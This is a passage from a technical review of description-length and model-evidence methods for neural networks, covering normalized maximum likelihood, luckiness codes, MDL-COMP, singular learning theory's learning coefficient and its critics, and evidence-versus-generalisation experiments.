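Without a limit on V, C is infinite whenever r ≥ 1, even in regular models such as one that estimates the mean of a Gaussian. In *Normalized Maximum Likelihood with Luckiness for Multivariate Normal Distributions*, Miyaguchi (2018) therefore describes NML as undefined even for normal distributions.

When d is at least N and X has full row rank, r equals N. The model can then fit every dataset perfectly, so the best-fit likelihood is the same for all datasets and the integral diverges in every direction. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) starts from this failure.

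For networks with a linear output layer, C is infinite whatever the rank of J. Multiplying the output layer's weights and bias by c multiplies every output by c, so a network that can produce some nonzero output vector z can also produce every vector cz. The best-fit likelihood does not decay along this line. If J has full row rank at some parameter setting, the network can exactly fit every dataset in an N-dimensional cone.

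In classification, C is finite because there are only finitely many labellings. But if a network can fit every labelling of n data points with K classes, each labelling has a best-fit probability of 1, and log C is n log K. For n = 1000 and K = 10, this is 2303 nats. NML then assigns the same probability to every labelling, so it compresses nothing, and any two such networks receive the same score. A linear classifier with 10 inputs, two classes and no bias can separate about 5 × 10²¹ labellings of 1000 points in general position, so its log C is at least 50 nats, compared with 693 nats for a two-class network that can fit every labelling.

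Finally, if the noise variance σ² is a free parameter, the likelihood of a dataset that the model fits exactly grows without limit as σ goes to zero, so the numerator of NML is infinite. In ordinary regression with r < N, exact fits have probability zero, but near-exact fits still make C diverge, even when the fitted outputs are confined to a bounded region. A lower limit on σ removes this divergence.

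### Rissanen's formula errs in the opposite direction

Jorma Rissanen derived a large-sample formula for the parametric complexity in 1996:

log C ≈ (d/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √det F(θ) dθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. The first term grows like the BIC penalty. The second measures how many distinguishable distributions the model contains.

For the model f(x) = θx with σ = 1, a thousand inputs whose squares add up to 1000, and slopes between −10 and 10, F is 1 and the formula gives ½ log(1000/2π) + log 20 = 5.53. This agrees with log C, since the exact C is 252 if we count only datasets whose best-fitting slope lies in the range. If we write the slope as θ₁ + θ₂ instead, the set of lines and C stay the same, but det F is zero everywhere, so the formula gives minus infinity.

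The same happens to every ReLU network, because the rescaling symmetry makes F singular at every parameter setting. Rissanen's formula gives minus infinity both in regression problems where the true value is plus infinity and in classification problems where it is finite.

Rissanen's proof requires the Fisher information F to stay between two positive bounds. Suzuki and Yamanishi (2018), in *Exact Calculation of Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code Length Using Fourier Analysis*, let it approach zero or infinity at the edge of the parameter space. They still assume that different parameters give different distributions, that the best fit is unique, and that its error becomes Gaussian with covariance F⁻¹/n as the sample size n grows. A singular F violates these assumptions.

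Once redundant parameters are removed, Rissanen's formula applies with r in place of d in any bounded region where r independent coordinates describe the network's functions smoothly and uniquely. A model's C is at least as large as that of any part of it, so the whole network's parametric complexity grows at least as fast as (r/2) log n for the largest such r. The evidence penalty can grow more slowly. For f(x) = θ₁ tanh(θ₂x), it grows like ½ log n if the true function is zero, while the parametric complexity grows at least like log n for every dataset, since C does not depend on the data observed.

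### Computing C from the density of the best fit

C is an integral over datasets, which may have thousands of dimensions. A common method integrates over parameters instead:

C = ∫ g(θ) dθ,

where g(θ) is the probability density of the best fit at θ when the data come from θ itself. In linear regression with full column rank, θ̂ is Gaussian around θ, and g is the constant √det(XᵀX)/(2πσ²)^(d/2).

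Suzuki and colleagues work through the exponential distribution with mean θ. The maximum likelihood estimate from n observations is their average, which has a gamma distribution, so g(θ) = nⁿe⁻ⁿ/(Γ(n)θ). The integral of g over all positive θ diverges at both zero and infinity. Over a range from θ_min to θ_max, it equals nⁿe⁻ⁿ/Γ(n) times log(θ_max/θ_min). For 10 observations and a range from 1 to 10, log C is 1.058, and Rissanen's formula gives 1.066.

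For discrete data, the method only regroups a sum, first adding the terms for datasets that share a best fit and then adding those totals over all best fits. For continuous data, the datasets that share a best fit usually have zero volume, so the inner integral would be zero. Suzuki and colleagues gave the first correct proof for this case in 2024. They use the coarea formula, as Hodgkinson and colleagues do for the output prior, but apply it to the map from data to best-fit parameters. The inner integral is then taken with respect to volume within each set of datasets that share a best fit, and its integrand is divided by the Jacobian determinant of θ̂ as a function of the data.

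The theorem assumes that θ̂ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the data moves the best fit by at most a fixed multiple of that change. It also assumes that there are no more parameters than data dimensions, and that the Jacobian determinant of θ̂ is nonzero for almost every dataset. Overparameterised networks have too many parameters to meet these conditions. Smaller ReLU networks violate the determinant condition. Their best fits are never unique, so one needs a rule for choosing among rescaled copies. A natural rule picks the balanced weights, but these form a set of dimension lower than d, so the determinant is zero for every dataset. The method becomes usable again only after a change to independent coordinates, which exist region by region.

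### Likelihood ratios that grow without limit

Singular models can also fit noise increasingly well as n grows. If a distribution θ₀ in a regular model generated the data, the best fit exceeds θ₀ in log-likelihood by about d/2 on average, however large n is. John Hartigan showed in 1985 that this gain grows without limit for a mixture of two normal distributions when only one component generated the data. Kenji Fukumizu extended the result to neural networks in 2003, showing that the gain grows at least as fast as log n if a smaller network generated the data and the model has at least two redundant hidden units.

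Fitting only the outgoing weight of a redundant unit, with its incoming weights fixed, improves the log-likelihood by ½Z², where Z is approximately standard normal. When the incoming weights are fitted too, the improvement is the largest of many such values. Two steep tanh units can form a bump around any one of the n data points, which gives about n nearly independent choices. The largest of n values of ½Z² grows like log n, and its median is about 5.8 at n = 1000.

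This matters for NML because C equals the average, over datasets drawn from θ₀, of the ratio of the best-fit likelihood to the likelihood at θ₀. Since the logarithm is concave, log C is at least the average gain in log-likelihood from fitting. This bound is loose even in regular models, where the average gain stays near d/2 while log C grows like (d/2) log n, so Fukumizu's result does not determine how C grows. The result does show why the theory of singular models usually assumes a bounded parameter space, since making the bump narrower as the sample size grows requires ever larger weights.

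### Restricting the data or the parameters

The simplest fix is to exclude the datasets that make the integral diverge. In linear regression, this gives the formula above that contains V. When r equals N, log C is log V − (N/2) log(2πσ²), which depends on neither X nor d, as Dwivedi and colleagues point out. With 100 outputs, each confined to a range of 6σ, the complexity is 87.3 nats whether the model has a hundred parameters or a million.

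Miyaguchi objects that no range chosen in advance is certain to contain unseen data, and a dataset outside the range has no code.

Restricting the parameters instead avoids this gap and keeps some information about the model. If the parameters of a linear model with full row rank must lie in a ball of radius B, the possible outputs fill an ellipsoid. When the noise is small compared with the ellipsoid's width in every direction,

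log C ≈ N log B + ½ log det(XXᵀ) + terms that are the same for every such model of the data.

If B is the length of the shortest exact fit, this is N/2 times the Interpolating Information Criterion for linear regression, up to a constant. Restricted NML and the noise-free evidence then give the same ranking of linear models that fit the data exactly. A real code has to choose B before the data arrive or use extra symbols to encode it.

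### Luckiness functions

A luckiness function v(θ) is a softer restriction. It gives every parameter setting a positive weight and lets the weight fall where a good fit would be surprising. The code is

q(y) = max_θ [ p(y | θ) v(θ) ] / ∫ max_θ [ p(z | θ) v(θ) ] dz.

Definitions vary. Suzuki and colleagues find the best fit without the weight v and apply v only in the normaliser. If v is 1 inside a region and 0 outside, their normaliser includes only datasets whose best fit lies in that region.

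Miyaguchi shows that the code above minimises a tilted worst-case regret, in which the benchmark on each dataset is the largest value of p(y | θ)v(θ) instead of the best-fit likelihood. The choice of v is therefore a subjective judgement about which parameters should get a short code. Miyaguchi also derives closed forms for multivariate normal distributions with unknown mean and covariance. As the variance shrinks, the luckiness function in that case goes to zero faster than the likelihood can grow, which removes the divergence caused by a free noise level.

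For a linear model with v(θ) = exp(−‖θ‖²/2τ²), the maximum over θ of the likelihood times v(θ) is a Gaussian function of y. Normalising it gives exactly the Bayesian evidence under a Gaussian prior of variance τ². The logarithm of the normaliser is the Occam penalty from earlier sections, ½ Σ log(1 + hᵢ/δ).

The luckiness code and the Bayesian evidence differ for networks. Take the single ReLU unit f(x) = a · max(0, wx) at x = 1, with v(θ) = exp(−(a² + w²)/2). The smallest value of (a² + w²)/2 that gives output z is |z|, so the code's density tends to ½e^(−|y|) as the noise σ goes to zero. At y = 0 this is 0.5, whereas the evidence grows like 0.2/σ because half of the prior mass lies where the unit is off. At y = 1, the density is 0.184 and the evidence is 0.067. The luckiness code depends on the largest v(θ) among the settings that fit the data, not on the volume of those settings, so the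 dead region causes no divergence here.

With this kind of v and fixed noise, the normaliser is finite for every fully connected ReLU network. The outputs grow at most polynomially with the weights, so large outputs require large weights, and the penalty on large weights makes the integral converge. The normaliser is still hard to compute, because this requires finding the best penalised fit to every possible dataset.

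### Predicting one label at a time

Predictive NML, which Yaniv Fogel and Meir Feder proposed in 2018, normalises over a single new label instead of a whole dataset. For a new input x, it tries each possible label y, refits the model to the training data with (x, y) added, and records the probability that the refitted model gives to y. Dividing by the total gives

q(y | x) = p(y | x, θ̂_y) / Σ_z p(z | x, θ̂_z),

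where θ̂_y is the refit that includes the label y. The logarithm of the denominator is the regret for that input.

In linear regression, let k = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Adding the new point to the fit shrinks its residual by a factor of 1 + k, so the denominator is 1 + k, and the prediction is a Gaussian of standard deviation σ(1 + k) around the ordinary least-squares prediction. The Bayesian prediction under a flat prior has standard deviation σ√(1 + k). The regret is larger for inputs far from the training data. For example, if f(x) = θx and the squares of the training inputs sum to 1000, the regret is 0.001 at x = 1 and 2.40 at x = 100.

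When X is column-rank deficient, the denominator is infinite again for any input x with a component along a null direction of X, because the refit can match any label without changing the fit to the training data. For other inputs it stays finite, even when d exceeds n, and the formula for k uses a pseudoinverse. A classifier that can memorise any new label gives each of the K labels probability 1 when refitted to it, so the normalised prediction is uniform and the regret is log K.

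A usable version must limit the refit, for example with a weight penalty or a small fixed amount of retraining. Bibas, Fogel and Feder applied the scheme to deep networks in 2019 and reported that the regret helps detect inputs unlike the training data. Each prediction requires one refit per class.

### MDL-COMP

Dwivedi and colleagues use luckiness codes to define MDL-COMP (from "minimum description length"), a complexity measure for linear models. The luckiness function gives each eigenvector of XᵀX its own penalty strength κᵢ. Assuming that the data are Xθ* plus Gaussian noise, they choose the strengths that minimise the average excess code length relative to the true distribution, add ½ log κᵢ for encoding each strength, and divide by n.

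Let ρᵢ be the eigenvalues of XᵀX and uᵢ the components of θ* along its eigenvectors. The best strength is κᵢ = σ²/uᵢ², which gives an average excess of ½ Σ log(1 + ρᵢuᵢ²/σ²). Adding the cost of the strengths yields

MDL-COMP = (1/2n) Σ log( ρᵢ + σ²/uᵢ² ),

where the sum has min(n, d) terms. The measure is finite when d exceeds n, where NML is infinite.

In simulations with n = 200 data points and independent Gaussian features, MDL-COMP rose linearly with d up to d = n and only logarithmically beyond. For d far above n, the n nonzero eigenvalues are all roughly d, so MDL-COMP grows like ½ log d, and multiplying the number of parameters d by ten adds about 1.15 nats per data point. When some directions of the feature space had much higher variance than others, the growth was not linear even for d below n.

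The logarithmic growth comes from the code length needed to state the strengths. If θ* has fixed norm and is spread roughly evenly over all the eigenvectors, each uᵢ² is about 1/d, so ρᵢuᵢ² stays roughly constant and the excess code length hardly changes with d. The strengths grow in proportion to d, and ½ log κᵢ grows with them.

That code length is also the weakest part of the definition. The term ½ log κᵢ is negative when κᵢ is below 1, but a real code length cannot be negative. Dwivedi and colleagues also leave out the code length needed to state the strengths to finite precision. At their usual resolution of 1/√n, this would add ½ log n per data point when d exceeds n, or 2.6 nats at n = 200. If X lacks full rank, the formula also counts strengths for null directions, which the code does not need.

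MDL-COMP is related to prediction error at the training inputs because, with the best strengths, the average squared error is at most 2σ²/n times the excess code length. The published bound lacks the factor of 2 and fails for weak signals. Computing MDL-COMP requires the unknown θ*, so Dwivedi and colleagues tune ridge regression with a version computed from the data. On small datasets, this version was competitive with cross-validation, and sometimes better, and took less computation. They extend the theory to kernel methods, but not to networks whose features change during training.

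### A description length built on the Fisher spectrum

Sun and Nielsen (2021), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, start from the failure of the Fisher integral in networks and replace the prior behind it. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to √det F(θ), gives an evidence with the same large-sample expansion as NML, and it is undefined when F is singular. Their prior is proportional to

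exp(−‖θ‖²/2s²) · √det( F(θ) + εI ).

The small number ε keeps the determinant positive, and the Gaussian factor limits the total volume. Under the further assumption that F is constant, their description length is, after they discard lower-order terms,

−log p(y | θ̂) + (d/2) log n + ½ Σ log( φᵢ + 1/(ns²) ),

where φᵢ are the eigenvalues of F. They conclude that many eigenvalues near zero make the last term strongly negative, so a network can become simpler as it gains parameters. They call this "negative complexity".

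One of the discarded terms is d log s. Restoring it makes the whole penalty ½ Σ log(1 + ns²φᵢ), the usual Occam penalty for a Gaussian prior of variance s². This penalty is never negative, and the same is true for any exact code built from a prior, because the evidence is an average of the likelihood and cannot exceed the maximum likelihood.

The negative values arise because Sun and Nielsen make a further approximation, replacing the logarithm with its second-order expansion around the mean eigenvalue. This expansion fails when the eigenvalues are very unequal. If 1% of them equal 1 and the rest are zero, with n = 1000 and s = 1, the exact penalty is 0.035 nats per parameter, but the expansion gives −19. Sun and Nielsen's plot, in which the description length falls as d grows, uses this expansion with hand-picked constants. They present the formula as a theoretical account and say it is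 not meant for practical model selection.

### A two-part code for singular models

The oldest kind of description length uses a two-part code, in which the sender transmits a distribution and then the data encoded with it. For a regular model, the sender rounds each parameter to a grid with spacing of about 1/√n, so sending the d parameters takes (d/2) log n nats. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) adapts this code to singular models by rounding distributions instead of parameters.

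1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite set of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of one of them.
2. Each distribution in the set receives a probability equal to the share of parameter volume that represents it to within ε. Its code length is minus the logarithm of that share.
3. The sender finds the best fit, sends the nearest distribution in the set, and then sends the data encoded with it.

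A coarse set makes the first message short and the data expensive. With ε proportional to 1/n, the data take only a bounded number of nats more than they would under the true distribution. The length of the first message follows from Watanabe's volume law, with learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m. The *redundancy*, the total excess over a code built from the true distribution, is therefore

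λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms.

These are the leading terms of the evidence penalty. In the earlier example K = a²b² on the unit square, the region where K is at most 1/n has volume 0.0079 at a million data points, so the first message takes 4.8 nats. Encoding both parameters on a grid of spacing 1/√n takes 13.8 nats.

The proof assumes a bounded parameter space, independent data from a distribution inside the model, and a log-likelihood that is analytic in the parameters. It also assumes finitely many possible outcomes, each with a probability above some fixed positive bound under every distribution in the model. Urdshals and colleagues consider the finiteness assumption easy to remove, but call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They treat each context window of text as one data point.

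ReLU networks do not satisfy the analyticity assumption, but the code still works because it uses only volumes. For the single ReLU unit with positive inputs and parameters in a square centred on zero, half of the parameter settings give the zero function, so sending that function takes at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats at any sample size.

### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues then ask whether networks with higher learning coefficients are harder to compress in practice. Suppose rounding divides parameter space into cells of side h. If the loss rises by at most ε within a cell, that cell cannot have more volume than the whole region where the loss rises by at most ε. Treating the two volumes as equal gives about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter.

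This argument is weaker than the theorem on redundancy, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the region where K is at most ε. For example, if K = a² and b has no effect, λ is ½ and the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter. But a must be accurate to about √ε, so rounding both parameters equally finely takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter, even though b needs no precision.

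They tested the relationship on Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. At checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps, they rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, choosing the range to keep the loss low. They recorded the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, and compared it with an estimate of the local learning coefficient from Langevin sampling.

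Over long stretches of training the relationship was close to linear, with R² of at least 0.98, though these fits leave out some checkpoints. The paper describes the linear quantity as the number of rounding values in its results and as a number of bits in its introduction, but the formula supports only the description in bits. The two fitted quantities also both rise during training, so part of the correlation may reflect a shared trend. Plotting the number of rounding values against training steps gives curves of similar shape.

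Other kinds of compression matched the estimates less closely. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, models with higher estimates generally had to keep more parameters, except that the curve for the 6.9-billion-parameter model flattened late in training. Models with higher estimates tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight, but the pattern was less clear when the noise was the same size for all weights. Removing attention heads produced curves too irregular to compare.

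The estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues list as a problem with current methods. The sampler's settings probably explain part of this. In theory, the inverse temperature β should be 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million data points, but they used nβ = 30 and a pull of strength γ = 300 towards the trained weights. By the earlier formula for the pull's effect, a direction in which the loss has curvature 10 then contributes half of its true value, and flatter directions contribute a smaller fraction. They therefore compare estimates only between checkpoints of the same model with the same settings.

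## Many data points or many parameters: which limit describes a real network

Singular learning theory lets the number of data points n grow while the number of parameters d stays fixed. The Interpolating Information Criterion keeps both fixed, with d greater than n, and takes the noise to zero. Users of Laplace's formula linearise the network instead of taking a limit.

### One model under two limits

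A linear model illustrates how much the answers can differ. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of d features that are uncorrelated on the data and have variance 1. Each weight has a Gaussian prior of variance 1/d, so the output has prior variance 1 for any d. Laplace's formula with the prior is exact for this model and gives the true Occam penalty. The model is regular, so its learning coefficient λ is d/2. The table shows the penalties in nats at n = 1000.

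| Parameters d | Noise σ | Exact penalty | λ log n | Noise-free limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 46 | 35 | undefined |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 2,308 | 345,388 | 2,303 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 347 | 345,388 | 0 |

With ten parameters, λ log n is 11.5 nats too low, and the gap does not grow with n. With 100,000 parameters, λ log n is far too high. Watanabe's expansion is still correct as n goes to infinity, but the terms it treats as bounded include −(d/2) log(dσ²), which is −345,388 in the middle row. These terms do not depend on n, but here they are as large as the leading term. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the bounded term gives no explicit control at any finite sample size, and develops bounds that do.

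The noise-free limit is accurate in the middle row and poor in the bottom one, where the noise is as large as the signal.

Laplace's formula is exact in all three rows only because the model is linear. How close a wide network is to linear depends on how its outputs scale with width. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, an online essay from April 2026, contrasts two scalings. If the sum over hidden units is divided by the square root of the width, the weights barely move during training, and the network behaves like linear regression on fixed features. If the sum is divided by the width itself, the weights' movement does not shrink as the width grows, and the features change. Linearising around the starting weights is therefore accurate for very wide networks only under the first scaling.

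### Degeneracy at the scale the data can resolve

In a nonlinear model, the right exponent can itself depend on n. Take one parameter w with a uniform prior on −1 to 1 and excess loss

K(w) = εw² + w⁴.

For any positive ε, the loss is quadratic near its minimum, so λ is ½. If ε is exactly zero, λ is ¼. But at a given n, the evidence hardly changes as ε goes from tiny to zero. The data confine w to values where nK is about 1 or less. If the quartic term dominates, w is about n^(−1/4), and the quadratic term contributes nεw² = ε√n, which is negligible as long as n is far below 1/ε². The evidence therefore shrinks like n^(−1/4) in that range and like n^(−1/2) when n is far above 1/ε².

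For ε = 0.01, the change comes around n = 10,000. The second column of the table gives the local exponent, the rate at which the negative log evidence rises with log n. The last two columns divide each approximation by the exact integral. As before, K stands in for the loss on a random sample.

| n | Local exponent | Laplace (εw² only) ÷ exact | Quartic (w⁴ only) ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 3.20 | 1.03 |
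| 1,000 | 0.30 | 1.92 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 1.06 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 3.26 |

With a thousand data points, treating the minimum as exactly degenerate gives a better estimate of the evidence than using the correct curvature. Which approximation is better depends on whether the curvature is large enough to detect with the available data. Exact degeneracy is the extreme case, where the curvature is zero.

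Dead ReLU units behave the same way. Suppose the true function is 0.01x, the inputs are positive with mean square 1, and the noise has variance 1. The model is the single unit a · max(0, wx) with standard normal priors on a and w. It can fit the true function exactly only when the unit is on, and λ is ½. But the half of the prior where the unit is off has an excess loss of only 0.00005 per data point, and it supplies most of the evidence until n is nearly 90,000. For n in the low thousands there is almost no log n penalty, as if the true function were zero.

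### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob makes this point against singular learning theory (SLT) in the online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory*. Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's formula becomes exact if the network stays fixed while n grows, but doubts that real networks come near that regime.

Small perturbations usually remove exact singularities. The loss w⁴, for example, is singular only because its quadratic coefficient is exactly zero, and almost any small change to the target or the data distribution makes that coefficient nonzero. Vaintrob therefore argues that a realistic loss has the same infinite-data limit as a nonsingular one, apart from small corrections due to the architecture's own symmetries. Lau and colleagues drop the assumption that the model contains the truth, but this does not avoid the problem, because the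 coefficient they define then belongs to the perturbed loss.

The other reason is dimension. In the table, each approximation is off by a factor of about 1.3 at n = 10,000. With 1,000 independent directions of this kind, the factors multiply, and each approximation to the log evidence is off by more than 250 nats. Vaintrob argues that, in the worst case, the sample size needed to guarantee the formula grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters, but concedes that worst cases are often not typical, so the argument is inconclusive without examples.

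For example, when a network approximates a matrix as a product of two others, its learning coefficient depends on how many of the target's singular values are exactly zero. In weight matrices from trained networks, most singular values fall off gradually, with the i-th proportional to roughly i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 500th and 501st differ by less than 0.1%, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat them as zero. Vaintrob reports that using a cutoff anyway gives the wrong power law for the evidence, but doesn't show the calculation.

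Another is a network that learns addition modulo a number. In a mean-field analysis, which describes a wide network by the distribution of its neurons' weights, each neuron's input weights are approximately a random draw from one fixed distribution. The leading term of the log evidence is then a penalty for each neuron, which is computed by numerical integration and, unlike λ, need not be a rational number. The analysis holds for sample sizes up to exponential in the number of neurons.

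### A network that learns zero

Vaintrob's most detailed case is in a later essay, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. The network has one input, 128 tanh units, one output and no biases, so it has 256 parameters. The true function is zero, which makes the model singular, and the inputs are Gaussian.

The argument expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs, so the loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. Because tanh is smooth, the k-th squared coefficient falls roughly like exp(−π√k), and only odd k occur. A component is visible only if n times its squared coefficient is at least about 1, which at a thousand data points leaves k = 1 and k = 3. The local exponent is at most half the number of visible components, so here it is at most about 1. The number of visible components grows like (log n)², and so does this limit.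 In a sampling experiment, Vaintrob's estimates rose roughly in proportion to (log n)².

The essay wrongly gave the limiting coefficient as 64, which the estimates could reach only at astronomically large n. Benjamin Gerraty pointed out that the true coefficient is much smaller, and Vaintrob agreed in the discussion below the essay. Wei and Lau list 5.36 for 115 tanh units and 8.36 for 280 in the same task, which puts the value for 128 units near 5.7.

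The correction weakens the example considerably. An exponent of 5.7 requires about twelve visible components, and by the decay law above, the twelfth (k = 23) appears at a few million data points. That dataset is large for such a small network, but not impossibly so. Vaintrob maintains that the basic problem remains, since the evidence still follows a different law below that size.

Gerraty also disputed the claim that the choice of activation hardly matters. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the coefficient does not grow with width. Vaintrob accepted this and added that some nonlinear activations also give low coefficients.

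### Replies from singular learning theory

Defenders of singular learning theory deny that it is a theory of infinite data. One of them, commenting below the April 2026 essay on deep learning theory, argues that most of the theory's mathematics concerns the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the expected loss. The commenter adds that the geometry of the expected loss shapes learning at ordinary sample sizes, as examples in Watanabe's textbook show. The λ log n expansion can fail at a given n, as can any use of Laplace's method, and only experiments can show where the expansion works.

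A critic in the same discussion replies that researchers can also work out cases by hand, and guesses that networks with more parameters than data usually generalise at dataset sizes too small for the λ log n term to outweigh the terms the theory drops. The critic also proposes modelling learning more simply, by conditioning the prior on the outputs lying within a fixed tolerance of the labels. The solutions then fill a full-dimensional region, so there is no singularity whose exponent could matter. This is close to the output-space approach, with the tolerance in place of the noise.

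The strongest reply does not rely on the infinite limit for measurement. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) studies networks that predict text. It decomposes the distribution of sequences into patterns of decreasing strength, called modes, and shows under assumptions about the network's gradients that local estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold. The inverse temperature β sets the resolution. The estimator therefore describes the loss for a simplified data distribution that keeps only the strong patterns, which explains how estimates can be stable even when the trained weights are not an exact minimum of the expected loss.

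For example, with the loss εw² + w⁴ and ε = 0.01, perfect sampling at nβ = 30, the setting that Urdshals and colleagues used for the Pythia models, gives an estimated learning coefficient of 0.26. At nβ = 72,000, which is Watanabe's temperature for a million data points, the estimate is 0.44. The learning coefficient is 0.5. All three values are correct, but the estimates are for finite n, while the coefficient is defined as n goes to infinity. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* draws the same distinction.

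*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes how proponents now treat the neighbourhood of the weights at each point in training as a small model of its own, and cites several experiments in support of this. Vaintrob accepts such measurements and considers the estimator well grounded at any finite scale, but objects to calling its value a learning coefficient and to assuming that a singularity explains it. Vaintrob also thinks Chen and Murfet's work does not answer this objection, because it simplifies the data but still explains the estimates by the geometry of the loss.

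The reply creates a problem for model selection. The negative log evidence is the sum of the local exponent over all scales, from the prior up to n, so the local exponent at one scale does not determine it. In the example at n = 10,000, its exact value is 2.68, but multiplying log n by the local exponent gives 3.38, and multiplying log n by λ gives 4.61.

### Tests at finite sample sizes

Wei and Lau plotted the posterior of the two-parameter network a · tanh(bx) at several sample sizes. When the true function is not zero, the true parameters are not at a singular point, and Laplace's approximation should eventually work. But the posterior was still far from Gaussian at n = 5000. The data quickly determine the product ab, which is the slope at the origin, but only the way the curve bends separates a from b. The plot is a reason not to rely on Laplace's formula at that sample size, or on the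 learning coefficient λ alone, since λ at such a point is 1, the same as BIC's d/2. Wei and Lau show the contours but do not measure the error in the model evidence.

Rao measured that error, but only in linear models, where every direction is either clearly constrained by the data or exactly null. Vaintrob says real networks lack this clean separation. Lau and colleagues checked the sampler against known coefficients in deep linear networks, but did not compare either with the model evidence.

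A decisive test would measure the evidence of nonlinear networks directly. Sampling the tempered posterior at many temperatures, rather than only the one WBIC uses, would do this and also give the local exponent at every scale. In small networks, a second method could check the result. The experiment would have to vary n and d separately, on both sides of d = N, and compare slightly perturbed targets with targets that a smaller network can reproduce exactly.

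The approaches predict different growth in the penalty as n increases. If d is fixed and already small relative to n, the penalty should rise by λ for each unit of log n. If Vaintrob is right about smooth networks that learn simple functions, that rate should increase before levelling off. If d is much larger than n, the penalty should grow in proportion to n. In the linear model with 100,000 parameters and σ = 0.1, going from 1,000 to 2,000 data points adds 2,308 nats to the penalty, whereas λ log n predicts an increase of 34,657 nats.

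## Whether an accurate evidence picks the network that predicts better

Lotfi and colleagues accept that the evidence is a sound way to compare fixed hypotheses, but argue that it is only loosely related to how well a trained network predicts new data. On this view, even an exact calculation of the evidence can favour the network that predicts worse.

### Probability under the prior and prediction after training

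The evidence is a product of predictions. By the rules of probability,

log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each term in the log evidence measures how well the model predicts one data point after learning from the points before it. Only the last terms measure the predictions of a model that has seen nearly all the data, but the first terms count just as much.

The Jeffreys–Lindley effect comes almost entirely from those first terms. When a model estimates the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, widening the standard deviation of its zero-centred prior from 10 to 1000 divides the evidence by about 100, and nearly all of that drop comes from the first observation. But after 20 observations that average 1, the two versions' predictive distributions for the next observation have means of 0.9995 and 1.0000 and the same variance, 1.05.

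The ranking can also be wrong. In the same setting, Lotfi and colleagues constructed a model with a narrow prior around the wrong mean. It fits the data poorly but has higher evidence than a well-fitting model with a vague prior.

Their clearest example uses sums of sines and cosines. They generated 100 noisy data points from a sum with nine frequencies and compared a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency one, giving every coefficient a standard normal prior. The three-frequency model can't represent the true function, but its log evidence was 53.8, against 28.9 for the nine-frequency model. Averaged over random orderings of the data, the nine-frequency model predicted the next point better after about 50 points. Its evidence stayed lower until the dataset reached about 297 points, because it had predicted the first few points badly.

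A better prior removes the conflict. The true coefficients shrink with frequency, and a nine-frequency model whose prior shrinks in the same way had about the same evidence as the small model and predicted as well as the large one. So the low evidence reflected a real fault in the prior on the coefficients, not in the choice of nine frequencies. Lotfi and colleagues therefore don't regard sensitivity to the prior as a defect of the evidence. They object to using the evidence to predict test performance, since people who select models are usually unsure which prior is reasonable.

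### Laplace scores and test accuracy

Lotfi and colleagues then tested Laplace scores on real networks, following the set-up of Immer and colleagues. They trained 25 convolutional and residual networks of different depths and widths on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared the ranking by Laplace score with the ranking by test accuracy. They measured accuracy using predictions averaged over 20 samples from the approximate posterior.

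With a prior precision of 100, the two rankings were positively correlated. As the precision fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the test accuracies hardly changed. The Occam penalty in Laplace's formula explains this, because lowering the precision from 100 to 0.001 increases the penalty by as much as 5.8 nats for every direction that the data constrain. A network with 100,000 more such directions than another can lose more than half a million nats of log evidence relative to it, which outweighs any difference in fit.

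Tuning the precision by maximising the score, as Immer and colleagues recommend, made the overall correlation positive, but with one precision for the whole network it was still negative among the convolutional networks. Using one precision per layer gave a better result. Lotfi and colleagues object that the theory doesn't specify how many precisions to tune, and that tuning too few or too many can break the correlation.

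A separate experiment trained six networks, with 62,000 to 20 million parameters, on subsets of 250 to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The Laplace score correlated positively with test log-likelihood on small subsets and negatively on larger ones.

These results use an approximate evidence, which may explain part of the failure. Lotfi and colleagues give an example where the data have mean sin(w) and w has a uniform prior from −α to α. Widening the prior adds equally good peaks, so the true evidence stays roughly constant, while Laplace's estimate falls because it includes only one peak. But the Gaussian-mean and sine examples use exact evidences, so approximation error can't explain the whole disagreement.

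### The conditional marginal likelihood

Their proposed remedy is to drop the early terms of the sum. The *conditional marginal likelihood* is the probability of the later data points given the first m − 1:

log p(y_m, …, yₙ | y₁, …, y_{m−1}).

The posterior from the first part of the data effectively becomes the prior for the rest. In the sine example with m = 85, this score was 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 11.45 for the three-frequency model, which reverses their ranking by evidence.

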